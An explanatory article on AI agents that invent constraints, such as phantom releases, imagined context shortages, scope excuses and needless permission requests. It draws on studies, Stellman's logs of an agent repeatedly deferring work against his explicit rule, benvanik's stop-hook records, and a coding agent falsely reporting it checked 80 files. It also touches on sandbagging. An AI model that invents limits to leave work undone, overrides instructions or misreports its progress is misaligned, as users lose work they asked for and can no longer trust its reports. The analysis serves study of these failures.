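# Constraints, rules and reasons that AI agents invent

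## What counts as an invented constraint

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task largely on its own, reading files, running commands and calling other software. An invented constraint is a limit, rule or requirement that an agent treats or presents as given, though nobody entitled to instruct the agent stated it and the situation does not support it. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix all 15 bugs on a list. The agent fixes 4 and reports that the other 11 "must wait for the next release", but the project has no release schedule or release branch, and no message mentions a next release.

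The agent's excuse has three parts: a limit (no further fixes for now), the authority the agent credits for that limit (a release schedule, and behind it whoever runs the project), and the work it excuses (the 11 bugs). Each part can be wrong separately. A release might be coming, but the limit is invented if nobody said that bug fixes must wait for it. Or the project might have frozen changes to its payment code, but if only 2 of the 11 bugs are in that code, the freeze doesn't excuse leaving the other 9. Some invented constraints excuse no work and instead make more of it for everyone, as when an agent asks permission for a step it was free to take.

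### Where a real limit would come from

To judge the claim about the release, we need to know how a limit could have reached the agent. An agent's principals are the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow, usually the user and the company that deploys it. The company gives its instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and that users normally cannot see. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The harness can impose its own limits, such as a maximum number of steps.

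The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model can take into account at once. This limit is real, but an agent can be wrong about how close it is. Many agents also read a memory file, which is a text file that an agent or user writes and that later sessions read as instructions or facts. A rule in that file may come from a principal, or from an earlier run of the same agent that had no authority to make it. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Reading it can show where a limit first appears, but a limit doesn't gain authority by appearing there.

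A user can therefore check a claimed limit by looking for its source in the instructions, files or tool outputs. For the 15 bugs, the user would search the original request, the repository, the memory file and the output of the commands the agent ran for any mention of a release. If the memory file mentions one, the user would still have to find out who wrote that line.

### Four kinds of claimed limit

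Some limits are stated explicitly, so anyone can point to the sentence that sets them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a staff-holiday task whose rulebook included the policy that "days off should be consecutive". In some runs the agent ignored this policy and produced broken-up holidays.

Other limits are inferred. Nobody stated them, but the evidence available to the agent supports them. If a project's configuration runs every test on an old version of Python, an agent should avoid newer syntax without being told. Users expect such inferences and complain when agents don't make them. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has an error category for agents that miss a constraint because the user only implied it. A blanket order never to assume an unwritten limit would therefore stop agents from inventing constraints but make them miss implied ones.

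A third group consists of real limits that the user cannot see. These are usually in the system prompt, and *ANCHOR* also has a category for cases where the harness's built-in instructions conflict with the user's request. To the user, an agent that obeys such an instruction can look exactly like one that is making up rules.

Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, released to the public on June 9, 2026, is an extreme example. Requests on cybersecurity or biology that tripped its safeguards went to a weaker model, and the user saw a notice. For work on building frontier language models, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to the original system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, which Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by modifying the prompt,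 by using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) or by fine-tuning a small share of its parameters. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and have no way of knowing it, as Goldman (2026) explained in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time, whereas hidden safeguards could be targeted more narrowly and let the company ship sooner (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the replacement. In Anthropic's own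 apps, a flagged request now goes to the most recent Opus model, and the user is told which model answered. On the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason.

The original arrangement was a limit without a claim, since Fable's replies cited no rule. It still shows a weakness in the source check. A user who got a thin answer about training infrastructure and searched the whole conversation for a cause would have found none, and would have been wrong to conclude that no limit existed. When a user can't find the source of a limit, the limit may be invented or its source may be somewhere the user can't see. Only someone who can read the system prompt and the provider's settings can tell which, unless the provider discloses them.

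A limit counts as invented when you search every place it could have come from and find neither a statement of it nor evidence for it. The release in the case of the 15 bugs is one example.

### Inferred or invented: a matter of degree

An agent can have more or less evidence for a limit, so the line between an inferred limit and an invented one is blurred. The line is unusually easy to draw in Chu (2026), *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, because each of the study's simulated office and coding tasks has a ledger that fixes which actions the agent may take freely, which it may not take, and which need a named person's approval. Partway through, the agent summarizes its work for its own later use. Chu checks the restrictions in that summary against sources listed in advance, and counts one as unsupported if it puts a requirement on an action that the ledger leaves free, or on a read-only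 tool, and neither the task's rules nor the user's request contains that requirement.

One summary listed "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki" as a next step. The ledger allowed the agent to publish there without approval, and the system had not rejected any earlier request. Chu classes this restriction as invented. In another run, the system rejected the agent's request to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", which was the wrong name for the target. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing the release notes at all required explicit approval, although the ledger allowed publishing to the correctly named target. Chu calls this restriction overgeneralized. The rejection had prompted it, and a new employee with the same experience might well have drawn the same conclusion.

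Even the wiki rule had some basis, since the system prompt in these tasks included the sentence "Some actions need approval", which is true but vague enough to invite guessing. The two restrictions differ in how much evidence the agent had and in how far its rule went beyond that evidence. Chu's sorting is rougher than the examples suggest, because it labels a restriction overgeneralized whenever the history contains a rejected or denied request, without checking that the restriction concerns that request.

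Careful readers also disagree about particular sentences. Two AI readers did the main labelling, and Chu reread 60 of the summaries, looking for false permissions as well as false restrictions. The human and AI labels matched on 78% of the items, which is modest agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 1 would be perfect). Chu found unsupported claims in 12 summaries where the AI readers had not jointly confirmed one. These readers all had the true permissions in front of them, so their job was easier than that of a user with a real codebase and no ledger.

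Whether a guess counts as an invented constraint also depends on how the agent words it. "I assume a release is coming; shall I leave the rest for it?" is based on equally little evidence as "must wait for the next release", but it makes clear that the agent is guessing and lets the user correct it.

### Neighbouring errors

Researchers mostly classify invented constraints as hallucination, a term first used for generated text that its input or the facts do not support. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the term to agents' actions and divided hallucinated actions into three types. An action can be unfaithful to the task instructions, as when an agent follows supposed user intentions that go beyond the stated task. It can be unfaithful to the interaction history, as when the agent repeats a step it has already finished. Or it can be unfaithful to the agent's observations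 of its environment, as when the agent clicks a button that is not there.

Agents invent constraints under all three headings. An agent may wrongly believe that the user wants only small changes (instructions), falsely say "you told me earlier to leave that module alone" (history), or wrongly claim that a tool is missing (environment). The imaginary release falls under both instructions and environment, since nobody gave the instruction and the project contains no schedule.

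To test for such errors, Zhang and colleagues ran agents on existing benchmarks, picked out steps where the situation encourages an agent to make something up, and saved everything the agent could see at that point. Each tested model then produced the next action, and a separate model graded it as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. In one saved scene, an agent has to get a colleague's approval for deleting several code repositories. The colleague asks a question that nothing in the task answers, and the agent replies "1-2 weeks", an estimate that becomes a constraint once somebody plans work around it.

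Among the models that completed the whole test, between 29% and 44% of each model's actions were hallucinated. These figures don't show how often current agents invent constraints, because they cover every kind of hallucination, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scenes were chosen for their difficulty. The benchmark's more lasting contribution is its distinction between hallucinated actions and merely wrong ones. For example, an agent that attempts the fifth bug and breaks the build through poor planning has made a mistake but has not invented anything.

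*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes a hallucination more precisely, as unsupported content in the version of the requirements or the model of the environment that an agent works from. In its example of an unsupported requirement, an agent writes software that silently drops duplicate refund requests, a business rule that the user's intent does not support. The agent builds this rule into the product, where it will affect customers, rather than using it to excuse unfinished work. The paper distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a gap that already exists in the tests.

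Other classifications make finer distinctions. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists "spurious constraint inference" separately from wrongly assuming that a tool is unavailable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, gives an example of the second: an agent declined to take a screenshot although it had a working browser tool. Both are invented constraints under the definition used here, because in both the agent assumes a limit that the situation does not support.

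A false claim of completion differs from an invented constraint. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) gives a second-hand example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check 80 files one by one, report any problems and fix those it could. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. Its report was false but cited no rule. If the agent had said that company policy allowed only 11 files per session, it would have invented a constraint to explain the same shortfall.

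A false completion report makes the user think the work exists, and the user can find the error by checking a log of opened files. When an agent invents a constraint, the user knows the work is missing but thinks it had to be left undone, and can find the error by checking the instructions. An agent can do both in a single message.

Open refusal is also different from inventing a constraint. An agent that says it cannot or will not do something, and gives its actual reasons, has taken what can be called an honest exit. Sometimes an agent's real rules forbid every honest exit, and the agent invents an outside obstacle instead. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calls this constraint-evasive fabrication. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is when a model does worse than it could on purpose. The model need not give a reason, and establishing that it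 sandbagged requires evidence about how it arrived at its output. A model can use an invented constraint to hide sandbagging, but identifying the invented constraint requires only checking the claim against its possible sources.

For the same reason, calling a constraint invented does not accuse the agent of lying. In another case from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, an agent had to scrap faulty LED boards with condensation damage. It asserted that water-damaged boards *must* be in a fridge, but the company's system had no fridge location and listed the boards in the warehouse with all the others. The agent searched for the fridge, got no results, and assumed that someone had already discarded the boards. It did not deceive anyone to its own advantage, and it relied on the made-up rule in its own next step. It is doubtful that a model's account of its reasons can ever settle what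 lay behind such a rule, but the source check does not depend on this, because it only compares the rule with the company's records.

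## Imagined deadlines and shortages of context

The agent that left 11 of 15 bugs for "the next release" acted as if time were short. Agents also wrap up tasks because they assume the context window is nearly full. These excuses sound plausible because deadlines and full windows do exist. A language model can't easily check them, since it has no clock of its own and can only guess how many tokens it has left unless the harness provides the count.

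### A release that nobody had planned

In 2026, Andrew Stellman published an unusually detailed account of imagined time pressure with the technology publisher O'Reilly. He was developing the Quality Playbook, an open-source tool that uses AI to find bugs. Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, planned the work, passed instructions to a second agent and reviewed the results. The project had no deadline. Stellman alone set the schedule, and he had told the model that every outstanding fix would go into the current release before work on another began.

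The model nevertheless proposed shipping what was ready and moving a few leftover items into the next version, which Stellman had not planned. He refused, but it made the same proposal a few minutes later, and then a third time. It made similar proposals every few days in new wording. During work on version 1.5.6, the model checked whether the release was ready, found four new items, and listed some of them under "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7". In the same message it recommended fixing three items now, citing Stellman's "no v1.5.7 deferrals" stance, which forbade the deferrals it had listed as acceptable.

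The model also kept using the phrase "carry-forward". When Stellman asked what this meant, it answered, "I was inventing a phantom future release to defer work into." Less than a day later, it put off 11 of the 15 problems that a code review had found. The next morning it proposed shipping with seven known bugs documented for later. It defended the plan by citing the no-deferral rule, writing that the alternative was "the silent-deferral pattern we've been disciplined against". Stellman had forbidden all deferral, but the model argued as if he had forbidden only undocumented deferral, so that listing the unfixed bugs would satisfy the rule.

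When the model proposed deferring work, Stellman could refuse, though he had to keep doing so for a month. In a worse case, the model told him it would defer two concerns unless he wanted them fixed now, then filed both as "deferred to v1.5.8" in the same response, recording the decision as settled before he could reply.

The second agent, which ran in Claude Code with its own fresh context, behaved similarly. It once listed deferring to a future release as one of three options, while noting that only the other two followed the standing rule. Stellman concluded from this that the problem was not caused by one overloaded conversation. He is probably right, but the two agents were not fully independent. Both products come from Anthropic, and the second agent took its instructions from the first, so it may have picked up some of the first agent's vocabulary.

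To find out how often this had happened, Stellman had Cowork search about six weeks of his chat history for attempts to make him defer work against his instruction. It found more than a dozen, including five where the rule was present in the same conversation. This is one user's record, and Cowork, the product under study, compiled part of it. Cowork may have missed cases or counted harmless ones, and nobody counted the occasions when it could have deferred work but didn't. The quoted messages are good evidence that the behaviour occurred and returned after correction, but not of how many other users would encounter it.

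A developer posting as asaaki made a similar complaint in *Frustration with AI Agent's Deteriorating Performance Despite Clear Instructions*, known here only from an aggregator's summary. After several hours, an agent began skipping steps listed in its instructions, explaining each time that it had "sensed urgency in the queue". It is unclear from the summary whether anything in the queue was urgent.

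Stellman's model never named a date. The idea that it felt hurried comes from a retrospective he asked it to write. There it attributed its habit of handing over unverified scripts to run to "velocity pressure", and added that "there was no actual time-critical deadline". Stellman treats such explanations as guesses to test. "Imagined deadline" therefore describes how the agent behaved, since nobody has shown that it held a belief about a date.

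### Stellman's three rules

Stellman's first remedy was to require an explicit safety pause in any script that performed a destructive operation. This fixed the failure that had prompted the retrospective but did not address the wider pattern.

He then banned closing lines of the form "want me to X", but replaced that rule within a day because the model could say "your call" or "the next step is X" instead and behave as before. It had likewise given up the phrase "carry-forward" earlier but kept deferring work.

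Before writing a third rule, Stellman gave the transcript of the troubled conversation to a fresh chat, where the model could read it as a document with no earlier answers of its own to defend. Its analysis identified a broader pattern, in which almost every response ended with a further action awaiting the user's approval. Stellman calls this continuation pressure and counts the phantom release as a case of it, since moving work to version 1.5.7 queues it for later. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher at King's College London who read his draft, suggested instead that the model cannot leave an item open, and that the phantom release is "a place to put open items so they stop counting as open". Stellman's transcripts fit either explanation, and he acknowledges that he and Soto were both judging the model from the outside.

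Stellman's third rule is in AGENTS.md, his agents' memory file, and begins "End responses at the resting state, not at queued work". After finishing a unit of work, the model must not propose specific next actions, declare future scope on its own authority (his example is "we'll need v1.5.8 for X") or leave work waiting for a signal. It should ask if it needs direction, and act if action is the next step.

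The rule describes what a finished response looks like and makes "done" an acceptable way to end one. Stellman cited *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) in support. By his summary, agents given 200 coding tasks that needed no changes made unwanted ones in 35 to 65% of cases, and they chose inaction only when the prompt framed it as a way to succeed.

He tried the rule across hundreds of turns of planning, code review, analysis and writing, and the old pattern had not returned by the time he wrote. He lists several reasons for caution. A parallel investigation had already found that the pressure had moved to something the rule did not cover. The evidence comes from two people over short periods, himself and Soto, who had separately written almost the same rule. He had also become so quick to notice the pattern that he could not separate the rule's effect from his own steering. The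 pattern he reports as absent is mostly a way of ending responses, but the deferral to version 1.5.8 happened while the model was filing a work item, so a rule about endings may not prevent it.

### Whether the model had forgotten

Stellman's transcripts include messages in which the model quoted the no-deferral rule, so at least in those messages, the trouble probably wasn't that the model had lost access to the rule as the conversation grew. Kruthof (2026) tested this explanation in a controlled setting in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, earlier titled *Models Recall What They Violate*.

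Each test begins with a research brief that contains 5 to 8 hard constraints, such as limits on resources, and 3 to 5 banned moves. A model writes a research proposal from the brief. In the pressure condition, the user then spends several turns asking for changes such as more novelty, a stronger design or another component. After each of the first five turns, the model has to restate the constraints word for word in a separate copy of the conversation. The answer never enters the main conversation, so it can't serve as a reminder. After six turns, another model scores the final proposal from 0 to 4 for adherence. A score below 4 means the proposal stretched or broke at least one hard constraint. Kruthof counts a run as "knows but violates" when the last restatement is at least 80% accurate but the proposal scores below 4.

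Across 2,116 runs with seven models, the restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and most of the shortfall came from answers that hit an output limit. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored the pressure runs, the share in which a model knew a constraint and violated it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The range was 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 scored the same runs.

The choice of scorer matters this much because 84.5% of the scores in pressure runs were 3 or 4, and the cutoff for a violation falls between them. When Opus was the scorer, 91.1% of the violating runs scored 3, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. Human raters, who scored 109 runs without knowing the model or condition, were stricter about outright violations, finding at least one in 36.6% of pressure runs, compared with 7.7% of runs in which the model wrote a single proposal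 and stopped.

The headline rates also include failures that pressure did not cause. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite already fell short in 42.1% of re-scored pressure runs after the first turn, and in 78.9% after the second. In a small pilot on coding tasks, the same model fell short in 19 of 20 runs without pressure and did no worse under it. Kruthof therefore does not claim that the finding applies to code.

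One result resembles what Stellman saw. The prompts asked each model to end with a checklist of the constraints. In 282 cases, one of the five commercial models departed from a constraint. The checklist mentioned that constraint in 229 of those cases and marked it as satisfied in 223, and it never reported a departure. A model can evidently state a rule and depart from it in the same message, so asking it to repeat the rule is a poor test of whether it is following it.

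Kruthof's reminders also had mixed success. In one condition, the models had to reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4. The rate of knowing violations fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. If forgetting had caused the violations, the reminders should have helped both models.

These experiments show that forgetting is not needed to explain the violations, but they do not reproduce Stellman's situation. The models broke limits they were given and did not have to invent any. The conversations were short by design, and the longest filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. Kruthof's user also kept asking for things that pulled the proposal away from the brief, while Stellman's later messages kept repeating the rule. Following the latest message could explain some of Kruthof's violations, but it would have made Stellman's agent stop deferring.

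A long conversation may still weaken a rule that the model can read. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials with 12 models, in which compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. The paper's explanation is that carrying out a positive instruction leaves an example in the conversation for the model to continue, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no trace. "Do not defer" is a prohibition, so it might fade in this way. But Stellman also phrased his rule positively, as an order to fix everything in the current release, and repeated it often enough to keep it recent. The length of the conversation may have contributed to his trouble, but it doesn't explain why the model assigned the work to a future release.

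### Context anxiety

A shortage of context is easier to study than a vague sense of hurry, because a model's belief about it can be checked against the actual number of tokens left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) gave the imagined shortage its name. In September 2025, Cognition adapted its coding agent, Devin, to Anthropic's new model, which was the first the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit, it summarised its progress and became more decisive about finishing.

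That is sensible when the window is filling up. But Sonnet 4.5 also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room and wrongly estimated that it was near the end. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term need not imply a feeling. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. An exact figure looks like a measurement, so users have little reason to suspect that it is a guess.

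The model also wrote more notes to itself as the window filled, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It ran several commands at once, which used up the window faster and brought on the anxious behaviour sooner. Cognition added reminders at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early, but these were not enough, and the company had to repeat them at the end. Cognition published no counts of how often any of this happened, but Anthropic later described the same behaviour from its own work.

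Sonnet 4.5 had an unusual source of information about its context window, Anthropic's API. According to *Context windows*, a page of the company's developer documentation, the API automatically adds a line to the system prompt stating the total budget, 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, it also adds the number of tokens used and the number remaining. Anthropic presented this context awareness as one of the model's advances.

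The countdown may explain why the model's estimates are so precise, since a model that keeps reading exact token counts can copy that pattern in its own figures. It doesn't explain why the estimates are too low. The model has to guess between updates, which arrive only after tool calls, but Cognition did not establish where the bias came from.

Cognition found an unexpected workaround. It switched on a test version of the model that Anthropic was offering, with a context window of 1 million tokens, but capped each session at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

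Anthropic's documentation suggests why this worked, though neither company has confirmed the explanation. The token budget stated in the system prompt matches the context window available to the request, so turning on the larger window would presumably have raised it to 1 million. When a session reached Cognition's cap, the countdown would then still have shown about 800,000 tokens remaining, rather than none as in the ordinary window.

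The trick replaced one false belief about space with another, since the model did not know about the real cap of 200,000 tokens. This did no harm because Cognition's own software could summarise the session and continue the work after the model reached the cap. For the same reason, many claims about a shortage of context do not justify stopping, even when the token count is accurate. A nearly full window limits what the model can read at once, but the work can continue if the harness can summarise the conversation or start a new session.

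Anthropic's 2025 prompting advice addresses this with sample wording for developers whose harness refreshes the context window. The prompt tells the model to save its progress as the limit approaches and never to "artificially stop any task early regardless of the context remaining".

### Context anxiety in later models

Prompts did not fully solve the problem for Anthropic either. One of its engineers, writing about building applications with agents that run for hours, compared two ways of dealing with a full context window. In compaction, the harness summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent carries on. In a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent, which reads a handover file from the previous one. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety was strong enough to persist through compaction, so it had to use resets, which made the harness more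 complicated, used more tokens and took longer.

The same engineer reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior on its own", and he dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that with Opus 4.5 the behaviour "was gone" and the resets "had become dead weight". The two accounts differ on whether any of the behaviour remained, and neither gives a measurement. Both concern Anthropic's own harness, so developers who run the model in other software may see different results.

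According to the current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic countdown. If Opus 4.5 did not receive it when Anthropic compared the models, the improvement may be partly due to the absence of the countdown rather than a change in the model. A fair test would show both models the same countdown, but Anthropic has not published one.

Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, suggests that token counts can still cause trouble. Its prompting guide recommends that developers avoid showing the model how many tokens remain. If a harness must show the number, the guide provides a reminder that the model has ample context and should not stop, summarise or suggest a new session because of the count. The model no longer gets a countdown by default, but a developer can recreate the old conditions by adding one.

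Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature, still in testing, that lets a developer give newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 an advisory token budget for a whole task. The model receives a running countdown and uses it to prioritize its work and finish in an orderly way. An agent that trims its work to fit such a budget is following a limit that a principal set, but a user who can't see the budget may mistake this for context anxiety.

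In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a case in which the pattern for "desperate" became active when the model recognised that it had used up much of its budget. The model reasoned that it needed to be efficient and went on with the remaining tasks. The budget in this case was real and the model did not give up, so it remains unclear whether the pattern can lead a model to stop early.

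Anthropic has deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, which makes the best-documented case of context anxiety largely a historical one.

### How long a model expects its work to take

Models are not shown how much time has passed, and they estimate time badly. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need, and it was then timed. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. They predicted tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that often finished in a few seconds.

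Two small open models instead underestimated how long tasks took. The median estimate was 0.55 times the true duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B, and neither model's estimates correlated significantly with the true durations. GPT-5 and GPT-4o tended to give longer estimates for longer tasks (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35), but the scale of their estimates was wrong.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that a model was trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people but has no access to its own speed. Generating 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and the model can't tell from the prompt which one it is running on. When asked for a duration, it bases its estimate on how long people take or on how hard the task sounds.

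To test whether models rely on apparent difficulty when judging which task takes longer, Garikaparthi assembled 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 correctly picked the longer task in only 2 pairs, fewer than expected from guessing, and GPT-4o did so in 6. The evidence for this shortcut therefore comes mainly from one model's answers on 11 pairs.

The models misjudged how long tasks had taken even after finishing them. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8. In another experiment, the models worked as agents with tools on six longer jobs, such as debugging a project or building a test suite. Their estimates beforehand were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10, and afterwards GPT-4o reported "30 seconds" for jobs that had run for 10 minutes.

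An agent that estimates its work on a human scale can use the estimate as an excuse to do less. Suppose a user asks for a set of old modules to be rewritten, and the agent replies that this is two weeks of work and proposes to do one module now. Two weeks might be a fair estimate for a programmer. But if the agent could finish in an hour, the estimate makes the job seem to need a schedule, and the remaining modules may be put off for no reason. The invented "1-2 weeks" in the MIRAGE-Bench scene could lead a colleague to postpone work in the same way.

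Garikaparthi measured the estimates but did not test whether agents do less work because of them. The errors can also make work look smaller, as when GPT-4o put a 10-minute job at 30 seconds. The models he tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, particularly in a harness that supplies timestamps. An accurate clock would show an agent how long it had been working, but the agent would still need a deadline from someone entitled to set one to determine whether it was late.

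## Invented limits on scope and permission

Besides claiming that time or tokens are short, an agent can excuse unfinished work by inventing limits on its scope or permission. The agent with 15 bugs to fix could fix 4 and report that the other 11 existed before its changes, are outside the scope of the request, or are in files it needs approval to edit. The first two excuses imply that the remaining bugs are somebody else's job, and the third implies that the agent isn't allowed to fix them until someone agrees.

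Claims about scope and permission are harder to check than an invented release date, because real limits on scope are common and people rarely write them down. A programmer asked to correct a date format doesn't also rewrite the payment code, and a careful one asks before deleting a database.

### Excuses caught by a script

A programmer who posts as benvanik recorded many such excuses while using Claude Code on systems software such as GPU drivers. He had written a stop hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to finish and can force it to continue. The hook searched the agent's last message for about 50 phrases. If it found one, it made the agent continue, with a correction as its next instruction. According to benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that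 report for him from the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and sorted the firings into five categories. The last column below is an interpretation, since the phrases contain no explicit rule.

| Category | Firings | Example | Limit the phrase implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership dodging | 73 | "not caused by my changes" | The agent must fix only the faults it introduced |
| Permission-seeking | 40 | "should I continue?" | The agent needs approval to finish the task |
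| Premature stopping | 18 | "natural checkpoint" | The task has stages, and one has just ended |
| Known-limitation labelling | 14 | "future work" | Someone has accepted the defect for now |
| Session-length excuses | 4 | "continue in a new session" | The session is too long to go on |

Stellman's agent did something similar to the fourth category when it assigned bugs to a release that did not exist. Excuses about session length, which resemble context anxiety, were the rarest.

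Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, brought the complaint to a wider audience with a GitHub issue in April 2026. She analyzed over 6,800 sessions and found that hook violations rose from zero to about 10 a day, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. These figures match benvanik's so closely that the two documents almost certainly describe the same logs, and they count as one piece of evidence. Laurenzo's statement that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences is additional testimony, but it comes without numbers.

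### What the counts can support

The totals do not agree. The five categories add up to 149 firings, 24 fewer than the stated total of 173. The daily counts add up to 176, three more than the stated total, even though their heading limits them to some of the projects. These discrepancies are small, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables against each other before publication.

The breakdown by category also depends on the order in which the script checks its phrases. It checks the ownership phrases first and stops at the first match, so if a message called a bug "pre-existing" and then asked whether to continue, the agent would receive only the ownership correction. If Claude sorted the firings by the correction each one produced, the table overstates ownership dodging and understates the other categories.

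The report emphasizes that the hook never fired before March 8. This is weak evidence that the behaviour was new, because benvanik added each phrase after an incident in which the model had tried to stop early, so the hook could not catch the first instance of each excuse. He also doesn't say when he installed the hook, and it could not have fired before that. The report separately counts how often he had to correct the model for dodging ownership. These corrections rose from 6 before March 8 to 13 after, a far smaller increase than the rise in hook firings from 0 to 173.

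He could have tested the claim better by searching his older logs for the same phrases. The report describes no such search, and Claude had deleted the January logs that contained much of his work.

A rate can't be calculated either. The 6,852 sessions run from late January to April 1, and the report doesn't give the number that fell within the hook's 17 days, or how often an agent finished without triggering it. On March 18 alone, the hook fired 43 times. In February, benvanik ran between one and three agents at once, and in early March he ran at least five. More agents would produce more excuses even if each agent behaved as before. But he typed about as many prompts in March as in February, so the chances to make an excuse may not have grown in proportion to the number of agents.

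Claude attributed the excuses to the model reasoning less before acting. This explanation fits poorly with Claude's own estimates, in which the median length of the model's reasoning had already fallen 67% by late February, when the hook had not yet recorded anything, and stayed roughly level from early March onwards. Either something else caused the excuses, or they began before the hook was in place to record them.

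Anyone with the logs could repeat the report's counts, so Claude's authorship does not make them wrong. But the closing note, where Claude describes "173 times I tried to stop working", is not independent confirmation. Claude also writes there that it cannot tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply. Its account of the cause is an interpretation of the logs, as an outsider's would be.

The logs are good evidence that Claude Code produced these phrases often enough in March to disrupt benvanik's work, but they don't reliably show when the habit began or how common it was among other users.

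### When the excuse is true

Some of the 173 messages may not have been excuses. The script looks for "existing bug" anywhere in a message, so it would block an agent that had written "I fixed an existing bug in the parser". It would also react to a remark that a function was "getting long". The report does not separate these harmless matches from real attempts to avoid work.

An agent that says a failure existed before its changes may be right, even if it is making an excuse. The memory file in benvanik's projects contained the rule "nothing is pre-existing". According to the hook's correction, all builds and tests pass in the main version of the project, so any failure comes from the agent's own work. This is a reasonable presumption in a well-kept project, but it can be wrong, because some tests fail at random and an earlier session may have left a fault in the same working copy. An agent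 can often check by running the failing test on the code as it was before its changes.

The rule combines a claim that the agent caused every failure it meets with an order to fix them all. benvanik could give that order, but it couldn't make the claim true. In his projects, an agent that wrote "this bug existed before my changes" and stopped could be right about the bug, but it was wrong to stop, because it had invented the limit that it had to repair only its own damage. In a project without such a rule, the owner may well want an agent to report an unrelated failure and leave it alone.

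When an agent asks "should I continue?", the work waits for an answer, just as it would if a rule required approval. Chu could check a claimed need for approval against a ledger, but an agent that only asks whether to continue hasn't claimed that a rule exists. benvanik thought an agent shouldn't ask if the only possible answer is yes.

The sample instruction in Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 is more precise. It tells the model to pause for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. The hook doesn't make these exceptions. If an agent asked "Shall I proceed with deleting the old database?", the question would match one of the hook's phrases, and the agent would receive the instruction "Do not ask. Proceed."

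The same guide warns that Fable 5 can stop to ask permission late in a long session, when it already has enough to proceed. Anthropic calls these cases rare and gives no figures, but they show that the behavior was not limited to the older model in benvanik's logs.

### Anthropic's account of the decline

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic explained several weeks of complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

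| Change | In effect |
|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 |
| A bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 |
| A length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 |

Only the change in reasoning effort could have contributed to the hook's recorded firings, which ran from March 8 to 25. The bug appeared on March 26, and the length limit was introduced three weeks later.

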